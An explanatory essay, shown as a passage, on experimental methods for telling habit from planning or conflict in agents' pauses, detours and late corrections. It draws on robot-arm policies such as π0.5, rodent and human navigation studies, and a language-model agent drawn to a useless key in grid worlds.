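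Some of a robot arm's pauses come from its software. π0.5 plans ten movements, carries out five and then plans again. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.15 to 0.17 seconds for each round of planning, so a real arm that waited for the result would stop briefly after every five movements. With pathway-separated guidance, each round took about 0.25 seconds. The extra time comes only from the added computation, but someone timing the pauses might conclude that guidance had made the arm more hesitant. In a simulator that waits for the policy, these delays don't appear in the trace.

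### Separating the causes of a pause

Comparing a run to the usual goal with a run to a new one can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of conflict with the habit. A better experiment has two new goals, one on the same branch as the habitual location and one on the opposite branch. Both are unfamiliar, but only the second requires the agent to turn away from the habitual location. The two routes should be equally long and difficult.

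| Cause of the pause | New goal on the old goal's branch | New goal on the opposite branch | Extra time before the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing goals | Short pause | Long pause | Fewer starts toward the old goal, if the agent has memory |
| Planning a route | Long pause | Long pause | Shorter pauses |
| Missing information about the map | Long pause | Long pause | No change, unless the agent can look around |
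| Poor control | Depends on the turn | Depends on the turn | No change |

Suppose the agent pauses for an average of one step when the goal is in its usual place, two when a new goal is on the same branch, and five when a new goal is on the opposite branch. The unfamiliar goal accounts for one extra step and the conflict for up to three more, though some of those three could come from a harder turn. To check, the researcher can train other agents with the usual goal on the opposite branch. If the long pauses switch branches too, the turn wasn't the cause.

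Extra time helps an agent that is planning, but it may also help an agent replace a habitual response, as it did for the people in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, so improvement with extra time doesn't settle whether an agent was planning. The errors an agent makes when time is short are more informative. An agent with a strong habit should go mostly to the old goal, while an agent that hasn't finished planning should also take wrong turns elsewhere.

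If a policy is memoryless, a researcher doesn't need to wait for a pause and can instead add up the probabilities of the actions that lead toward each goal at the fork. Nearly equal totals are much better evidence of competing goals than a long stop.

### Changes of mind in mid-reach

A late correction could mean that the agent set off out of habit and then switched to following the command. People sometimes reverse a decision mid-movement. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) asked people to judge a noisy visual display and indicate their answer by moving a handle. People received no new information once they started moving, but on some trials they moved toward one answer and then turned to the other.

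The researchers explain this with a delay in processing. The brain adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold, and the hand starts to move while some of the evidence the eyes have already received is still being processed. Suppose a total of +10 starts a movement to the right, and the remaining evidence adds −15. The total falls to −5, and if that passes a second threshold, the hand turns left.

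This shows that a turn can reflect a real change in the choice of target even when nothing outside the person has changed. But the person's goal of reporting the display correctly stayed the same throughout. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a late change of target than for one goal overcoming another.

The explanation also doesn't transfer easily to robot policies. π0.5 processes its instruction again each time it plans and keeps no running total of evidence, so a change of target has to come from a new camera image, a new robot position or fresh random noise. In the mid-rollout tests described earlier, a new instruction had almost no influence at step 20 and considerably more at step 60. This is consistent with a command regaining its influence, but the estimates don't show that any arm heading to an old goal turned around by itself.

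A correction can come late partly because the policy takes new observations infrequently. π0.5 takes one after every five movements. SmolVLA carries out 50 movements between observations by default, which Zhang and colleagues reduced to 10 for their main comparisons. With the default, the arm could react only six times in a 280-step episode, so a correction that starts at step 50 may be the earliest possible.

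### Tracking the wrong object

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest reason to distrust late turns. In their tests on the Object suite, Chen and colleagues left the instruction unchanged and moved the objects:

| Change to the scene | Rollouts | What π0.5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged the target with another object | 30 | Kept to the original behaviour in 25, followed the target in 3, did another trained task in 2 |
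| Shifted the target by 10 cm | 30 | Followed the target in 25, did another trained task in 4, failed to move coherently in 1 |
| Exchanged the target with another object, then shifted that object by 10 cm | 9 | Followed the wrong object in all 9 |

When the researchers shifted the target by 10 cm, the arm mostly went to the target's new position, so it wasn't replaying fixed coordinates. But this isn't good evidence that the arm was pursuing the named object, because it tracked the wrong object just as smoothly in the combined change.

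With only nine rollouts, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 70% to 100%. But the result fits the 30 simple exchanges, where the arm mostly kept to its original choice. The arm used vision to adjust its movement but not to correct its choice of object.

A small adjustment can look like a large change of mind. Suppose an object was 50 cm straight ahead in training and is now 10 cm to the right of that spot. An arm that responds to the new position from the start only has to aim about 11° to the right. If it first moves 40 cm toward the old spot, the object is then 10 cm ahead and 10 cm to the right, so the arm has to turn 45°. The turn gets sharper the later the arm responds, even though the target stays the same.

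In the trace of this path, heading error shows a sharp turn, but the correction time based on distance shows no correction, because the arm was getting nearer to the object even while it headed for the old spot. Neither measure shows which object the arm was pursuing.

### How far visual adjustment reaches

If late turns are mostly local adjustments, they should work for small displacements and fail for large ones. Zhang and colleagues moved a bowl, a packet of cream cheese and a wine bottle to six new positions each in the Goal scenes and left the old places empty. The table gives the share of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the moved object:

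| Policy | Moved less than 20 cm | Moved 20–30 cm | Moved more than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |

In π0 and π0-FAST, attention from the object's name doesn't reliably follow the moved object. Both policies still reached some nearby objects, so an arm can apparently adjust to an object close to its path without finding it by name. Almost all of these successes disappeared beyond 30 cm.

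The exact distances shouldn't be taken as general limits, because there were only four scenes in each of the two nearer groups and ten in the farthest. With ten objects from the Object suite, π0.5 reached 179 of 200 targets that were moved less than 20 cm, but only 16 of 143 (11%) that were moved 20 to 30 cm, compared with 55% in the Goal scenes. Success declines with distance in both sets, but how steeply depends on the objects and the layout.

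Another of the researchers' tests suggests that most of the distant objects were within the arm's range. To see how much a stronger signal toward the target could help, they added a push toward the object's true position and suppressed the instruction's direct influence on the movement. π0.5 then reached 81% of the targets beyond 30 cm, but it completed only 18% of the tasks, so reaching the right object was not the only difficulty.

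Zhang and colleagues suggest that visual feedback mostly refines a movement that the instruction has already directed toward a familiar place. As evidence, they report that attention from π0.5's action tokens to the requested object fell as the gripper got farther from the object, especially in the wrist camera's images. But attention from the object's name stayed high in the main camera's images.

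This plausibly explains the distance results, but the attention data don't establish it, partly because a wrist camera shows less of a distant object anyway. In the masking experiments, blocking the direct route also more than doubled the reaches for moved objects but hardly changed the action tokens' attention to the object. The destination can therefore change a lot without a matching change in attention.

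Interfering with the feedback would be more convincing. A researcher could freeze the wrist camera's image when the gripper is 15 cm from the object, then shift the object by 5 cm. If the arm no longer adjusts to small shifts but still reaches for the same object, the wrist camera is refining the movement, not selecting the target.

### A test for a true correction

A late turn is good evidence that the command now controls the agent's behavior only if the turn changes which target the agent pursues and that change depends on the command.

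Suppose an arm is told to pick up the butter, but it starts toward the soup and then turns to the butter. To find out what it was pursuing, a researcher can save the simulator's state before and after the turn, then continue from copies of each state, moving the butter by 5 cm in one copy and the soup by 5 cm in another. If the arm changed targets, it should follow the soup's shift before the turn and the butter's shift after it. In Chen and colleagues' combined change, the arm also followed an object, but it was the wrong one, and nothing indicates that the arm ever changed targets.

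To test whether the turn depends on the command, the researcher returns to the state just before it and changes only the instruction. The useful number is the difference

command effect = P(turn to butter | "butter") − P(turn to butter | "soup")

Suppose the arm turns to the butter in 30 of 40 runs with the butter instruction and 28 of 40 with the soup instruction. The command effect is 0.05, so the scene explains nearly all of the turns. This could happen if the arm finds nothing at the old place and goes to the nearest visible object. If the counts are 30 and 4, the effect is 0.65, and most of the turns depend on the command. The paired runs should use the same random noise and start with no queued movements, because different noise or leftover movements could produce a difference unrelated to the instruction.

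A turn can pass both tests even if the agent was not storing the commanded goal during the detour. For example, a mouse whose network has no memory could pass both by drifting toward its usual corner and then turning to nearby cheese.

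## When a visit to a familiar place is evidence of habit

A mouse that passes through its usual corner may be going there out of habit, or the corner may be on the way to its goal. If an agent's habitual location is at (0,8) on the open grid and its commanded goal is at (0,12), every direct run passes through the habitual location. A place can also attract any agent, whatever its training, because it is bright or close to a landmark. Or the agent may come across the place while searching for a goal it can't find.

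In one of the best-known studies of animal navigation, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) taught rats a series of turns that led to food, then blocked that route and opened new corridors. The rats chose the corridor that led most directly to the food, as if they had a map. But a light hung above the food throughout, and *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018) points out that the rats could simply have approached the light. When Wilson and Wilson gave people the same task in a virtual maze with no distinctive cues near the goal, people didn't choose the direct corridor. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* reviews 47 such experiments. Subjects preferred the shortcut in only 17% of them, hardly more than the 13% in which they preferred a path with no remarkable features.

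An agent can also take a long path because it is searching, even if it has no old goal. In *Learning-Induced Shifts in Mice Navigational Strategies*, Vallianatou, Alonso and colleagues (2021) trained mice to find food in a large maze of linked hexagons with 24 junctions. Even with practice, the mice typically took paths 1.5 to 2 times as long as necessary. The researchers then simulated a mouse that turned at random until it came close to the food, usually within about two junctions, and then ran straight there. Its path lengths closely matched those of the real mice, although it had no old goal. The match doesn't rule out a pull toward old food locations in the real mice, because the researchers didn't fit the simulation to visits there.

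### What four controls can rule out

A researcher can remove the command, count visits to a matched place that never held a reward, train a second agent with a different habitual location, or remove the familiar object. Each explanation of a visit makes its own predictions:

| Reason for the visit | Without the command | At the matched place | Agent trained elsewhere | Without the familiar object |
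|---|---|---|---|---|
| The place is on the way | Fewer visits | As many visits | No change | No change |
| The place attracts any agent | No change | Fewer visits | No change | Fewer visits, if the object is the attraction |
| The agent is searching | Hard to predict | As many visits | No change | No change |
| Training made the place habitual | As many or more, unless the command triggers the habit | Fewer visits | Fewer visits | Fewer visits, if the habit is tied to the object |

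Training a second agent is the most informative control, because the behavior should change only if training draws the agent to the familiar place. It also usually takes the most resources, so it makes sense to try the other controls first.

### Running the agent without its command

The path an agent takes through a scene without a command shows its default there. Suppose it visits the habitual place in 80 of 100 rollouts without a command and in 30 of 100 when a command sends it elsewhere. The command can't be the reason for those 30 visits, since it makes visits less common.

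*LangForce* ran a similar test on 24 table-top tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. A policy trained on images alone succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for a policy that also received instructions. Seeing the scene was therefore enough to reach nearly the same success rate.

However, this comparison involves two separately trained policies. It shows what a policy can learn from the scene, but not what the instructed policy would do without its instruction. These can differ a lot. On LIBERO's Object suite, the policy in *LangForce* that was trained and tested without instructions almost always succeeded, while π0, which was trained with instructions, mostly failed when tested without them.

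*LangForce* explains the small gap between its two policies with an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the image v is known. The right side is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If every training scene has a single task, the right side is 0, so the instruction can't add any information about the action. With ten equally likely tasks per scene, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Good performance without instructions shows that the agent has a default behavior, but not that this default would override a new command.

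The researcher should also record the default in the same scene as the detour, because a default that appears in one scene may be absent from another. In another *LangForce* test, a policy trained on images from real robots fitted its training data reasonably well without instructions, but almost never succeeded in a simulator that looked different.

Removing the command can also hide a habit that depends on it. For example, π0 returns to where the named object was during training, but without the name it could stop doing so, even though training caused the habit. It is then better to name another familiar object, as Zhang and colleagues did.

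### Counting visits to a matched place

Researchers who use the water maze sometimes move the hidden platform after training and measure how often animals return to its old position. Vallianatou and colleagues used a similar test in the hexagon maze. After moving the food, they measured how often each mouse crossed the old food location and how long it stayed there. They did the same for two control junctions, one on the inner ring of the maze and one on the outer ring. Both were at least three passages from the food locations and from each other, and neither was on the way between the old and new food locations.

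For an artificial agent, the matched place should be as far from the start as the habitual location, as easy to enter, and as far from the route to the commanded goal. With the commanded goal at (8,0) and the habitual location at (0,8), the mirror-image square at (0,−8) meets all three conditions. The same radius must also define a visit to either place.

Suppose 30 of 100 rollouts visit the habitual place and, in a separate set, 12 of 100 visit the matched place:

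excess = 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18

standard error = √(0.30 · 0.70/100 + 0.12 · 0.88/100) ≈ 0.056

95% interval = 0.18 ± 1.96 · 0.056, or about 7 to 29 percentage points

If the places are well matched, about 12 of the 30 visits would have happened without any habit. The calculation doesn't show which 12, so no single visit can be labelled as habitual.

Researchers will often count both kinds of visit in the same 100 rollouts. If no rollout visits both places, the interval widens slightly and runs from about 6 to 30 points.

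Repeated runs in the same maze are a much bigger problem. Suppose the 100 rollouts in each set come from ten mazes with ten runs each, and the outcomes of runs in the same maze have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 9 · 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, and the interval widens to about −8 to 44 points, which includes zero. Such correlation can easily occur, since rollouts for the same pair of tasks usually ended the same way in Chen and colleagues' experiment with substituted task states. Adding mazes therefore helps much more than adding runs in each maze.

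Vallianatou and colleagues also randomly reassigned the food locations among trials and recalculated their measures. The improvement with practice disappeared, which is good evidence that the mice had been learning where the food actually was. The equivalent test for an agent is to recount its visits using other agents' habitual locations. If those give the same excess, the agent's own training history probably doesn't explain it.

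### Training a second agent somewhere else

Two places can be equally far away and still differ in ways the researcher hasn't noticed. To check for this, the researcher can train a second agent with its goal at the matched place and give both agents the same new command. Suppose 100 rollouts per agent produce these results:

| Usual goal in training | Visits to (0,8) | Visits to (0,−8) |
|---|---|---|
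| (0,8) | 30% | 12% |
| (0,−8) | 25% | 17% |

Both agents visit (0,8) more often, so most of the original excess of 18 points has nothing to do with where the goal was in training:

effect of training = [(30 − 12) − (25 − 17)] / 2 = 5 points

general preference for (0,8) = [(30 − 12) + (25 − 17)] / 2 = 13 points

The 95% interval for the effect of training is roughly −3 to 13 points, so there may be no habit. If the second agent had instead visited (0,8) in 12% of rollouts and (0,−8) in 30%, training would account for the whole excess.

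Animal researchers often vary the reward's location between subjects. Vallianatou and colleagues balanced the food locations across their mice, and in *Melamine disrupts spatial reversal learning and learning strategy*, each rat's food was always in the same arm of a maze, but the arm differed between rats. Studies of artificial agents should also use several agents per location, since two networks trained in the same way can differ by chance. The maze networks were trained with cheese regions of different sizes, but all in the same corner, so they don't provide a control for location.

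Removing the familiar object tests only whether the visits depend on that object being there. In *LIBERO-PRO*, the robot arm still reached for the usual spot when the bottle was missing, so the bottle's presence was not causing the reach. If the arm had stopped going there, that would have shown that the object mattered, but not whether the arm went to it because of training.

### When a habit leads away from the familiar place

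An agent can have a habit of making a particular movement. From a new starting point, that movement can take it somewhere it has never been rewarded, so our assumption so far that a habit leads to a familiar place does not always hold.

*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes how a plus-shaped maze can distinguish two kinds of learning. In training, the rat always starts in the same arm, say the north one, and the food is always in the west arm. The rat can learn to go to the food's location, which is called place learning, or to turn right, which is called response learning. Both produce the same path until the researcher starts the rat from the south arm. A place learner then turns left to reach the west arm, while a response learner turns right and ends up in the empty east arm.

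Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, trained rats in such a maze for 14 days and tested them once from the opposite arm on day 8 and once on day 16. Before each test, they injected either a salt solution or lidocaine, which temporarily switched off one of two brain regions:

| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt solution | Went to the food's usual place | Repeated the usual turn |
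| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the usual turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the food's usual place | Went to the food's usual place |

With more training, the untreated rats stopped going to the familiar place and made the familiar turn instead. That turn was habitual, so a researcher who counted only visits would wrongly conclude that the rats' habit had weakened. Researchers should therefore decide in advance whether the suspected default is a destination or a movement, and start some rollouts from a place where the two lead in different directions.

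By day 16, rats would normally repeat the turn, but with the caudate nucleus switched off they went to the food's usual place. They evidently still knew where the food was while the habit controlled their behaviour. Blocking π0.5's direct route had a similar effect on its reaches for moved objects.

The number of days doesn't transfer to other mazes. Goodman's review finds that either kind of learning can dominate, depending on the amount of training, the visual surroundings and the animal's emotional state. In *Glutamate infused posttraining into the hippocampus or caudate-putamen*, Packard (1999) strengthened one kind or the other, depending on which brain region he infused with glutamate after training, so two rats with the same training can have different defaults.

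### Familiar routes and shortcuts in people

In tests of human navigation, people often learn a maze by following one fixed tour, then try to find particular objects. On some trials a shortcut is available, while on others the tour's route is at least as short as any alternative. In a desktop version with 128 people, some took none of the available shortcuts, some took all of them, and many took only some.

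A person who keeps to the tour's route may be following habit or may not know that a shortcut exists. In *Stress affects navigation strategies in immersive virtual reality*, Varshney, Munns and colleagues (2024) tested 48 people as they walked through a virtual maze in a headset. On average, participants took the shortcut on about half of their successful trials. Those who were worse at pointing toward objects they couldn't see took fewer shortcuts, so some of the people who followed the familiar route probably didn't know the maze well enough to take another.

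On some trials the researchers added a shorter time limit, threatening music, darkness and fog. The odds of taking a shortcut fell by about a third, which would lower a rate of 50% to about 41%. The drop was larger among people who knew the layout better. This suggests they fell back on the familiar route even though they knew a shorter one, but for people who rarely took shortcuts anyway, the rate could not fall as far. The fog hid everything more than 2.5 metres away, so some people may not have seen the way to the shortcut.

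A better way to tell habit from ignorance is to change where the person starts. *Neural signatures of reinforcement learning correlate with strategy adoption during spatial navigation* reports that some people followed their established route when they started on it but took the shortest path when they started elsewhere, so they could plan a short path but didn't always do so. Researchers can run the same test on an artificial agent by starting it off its familiar route. If it takes efficient paths from there, poor navigation probably doesn't explain its detours.

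Route length alone is a poor guide to habit. *Tracing a Route and Finding a Shortcut* reports that 50 of 116 people found one of the two shortest routes and 13 retraced the route they had learned. Another 18 took routes much longer than the learned one, with no apparent strategy. If habit were measured by path efficiency, these 18 would appear the most habitual, although they weren't following the familiar route.

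Habitual routes also seem to depend on narrow training. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014), people explored a maze freely instead of following a tour. The routes they later took most often were ones they hadn't travelled while learning.

### A language-model agent and a useless key

The same problem is harder with language models, because their habits may come from vast amounts of text that nobody chose for the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in small grid worlds. The model received the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and chose one move at a time. The researchers compared its moves with the shortest routes, computed with a search algorithm.

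The agent made inefficient moves even with nothing to distract it. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. The researchers also used the model's activity to reconstruct its internal representation of the grid, and about 58% of its wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid. This suggests that many mistakes came from errors in this representation, not from another goal. But the reconstructions were blurry, and replacing the activity in any single layer did not change the agent's move in any of 456 attempts, so the causal link remains uncertain.

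The researchers then added a key to some of the grids:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| The key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without the key | 75.5% | – |

In the grids with a key but no door, 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves took it toward the key. Judging whether this shows attraction to the key requires a baseline. In a corridor with the goal at one end and the key at the other, every wrong move along the corridor leads toward the key, whatever caused it. The right baseline is the share of non-optimal moves toward the same square when the key is removed from the grid.

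The grids with two equally short routes are a better test, because picking up the key costs no extra steps. The researchers also ran these grids without the key as a control, but they don't report how often the agent still took the same route. If it did so half the time, 67.3% would be a clear effect, since the 95% interval for about 100 rollouts runs from roughly 58% to 77%, but if it did so 65% of the time, the key added almost nothing.

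The other comparisons don't answer this question. Success rates on grids with and without the key differ by about 4 points, with an interval of roughly −16 to 8, so the difference could easily be chance. On average, paths with and without the key shared 65.6% of the squares visited by either, but the agent's choices are partly random, so two runs without the key would also differ. Arghal and colleagues found that reflecting or rotating ordinary grids did not significantly change performance, but their accuracy measure counts either of two equally short routes as optimal, so it would miss a preference for one side.

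Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent goes to the key because its training text associates keys with progress in games. This is plausible, but a simpler possible explanation is the prompt. Even for grids with no door, it includes the advice that keys can unlock doors and that the agent must pick up the key before it can open one. An agent that takes this advice too literally would collect the key even if it had learned no association from games. The agent might also be attracted to any unusual symbol on the grid.

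A researcher could separate these explanations by varying the prompt and the object independently. The prompt would either include or omit the rules about keys, and the object would be either a key or something neutral, such as a painted tile. If the agent goes to the key even without the rules but ignores the tile, an association from training is the best explanation. If it goes to both objects equally often, it is probably drawn to unusual symbols.

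Even a clear preference for keys wouldn't show that games caused it, because keys are also useful in stories and everyday life. The equivalent of training a second agent elsewhere would be training a language model without text about games, which would take a lot of compute. It would take less compute to train a copy of the model further on games in which keys are traps. If the copy then avoided keys, we would know that training can change the association, but not where the original model got it.

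Such agents can also revisit places for reasons unrelated to familiar objects. When the researchers hid most of the grid until the agent came near, GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-5.1-Thinking both retraced their steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends. Anyone studying old goals in a partly hidden environment would need to subtract these visits.

Language-model agents also write out their reasoning before they move, but this text is less direct evidence of the reason for a detour than the movement itself. A step toward the key is part of the behaviour we want to explain, whereas a sentence about the key may have no effect on the next move. The agent can mention the key and walk past it, or go to the key after writing only about the goal.

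The reasoning also makes hesitation harder to measure. Once the model has written its reasoning, the probability of the move it names is close to 1, even if it would choose differently in another run. Arghal and colleagues therefore estimated the model's action probabilities from repeated runs. A researcher could also use repeated runs to test whether the reasoning affects the move. They would delete every mention of the key from the written reasoning, let the model choose again, and compare how often it steps toward the key with and without those mentions.
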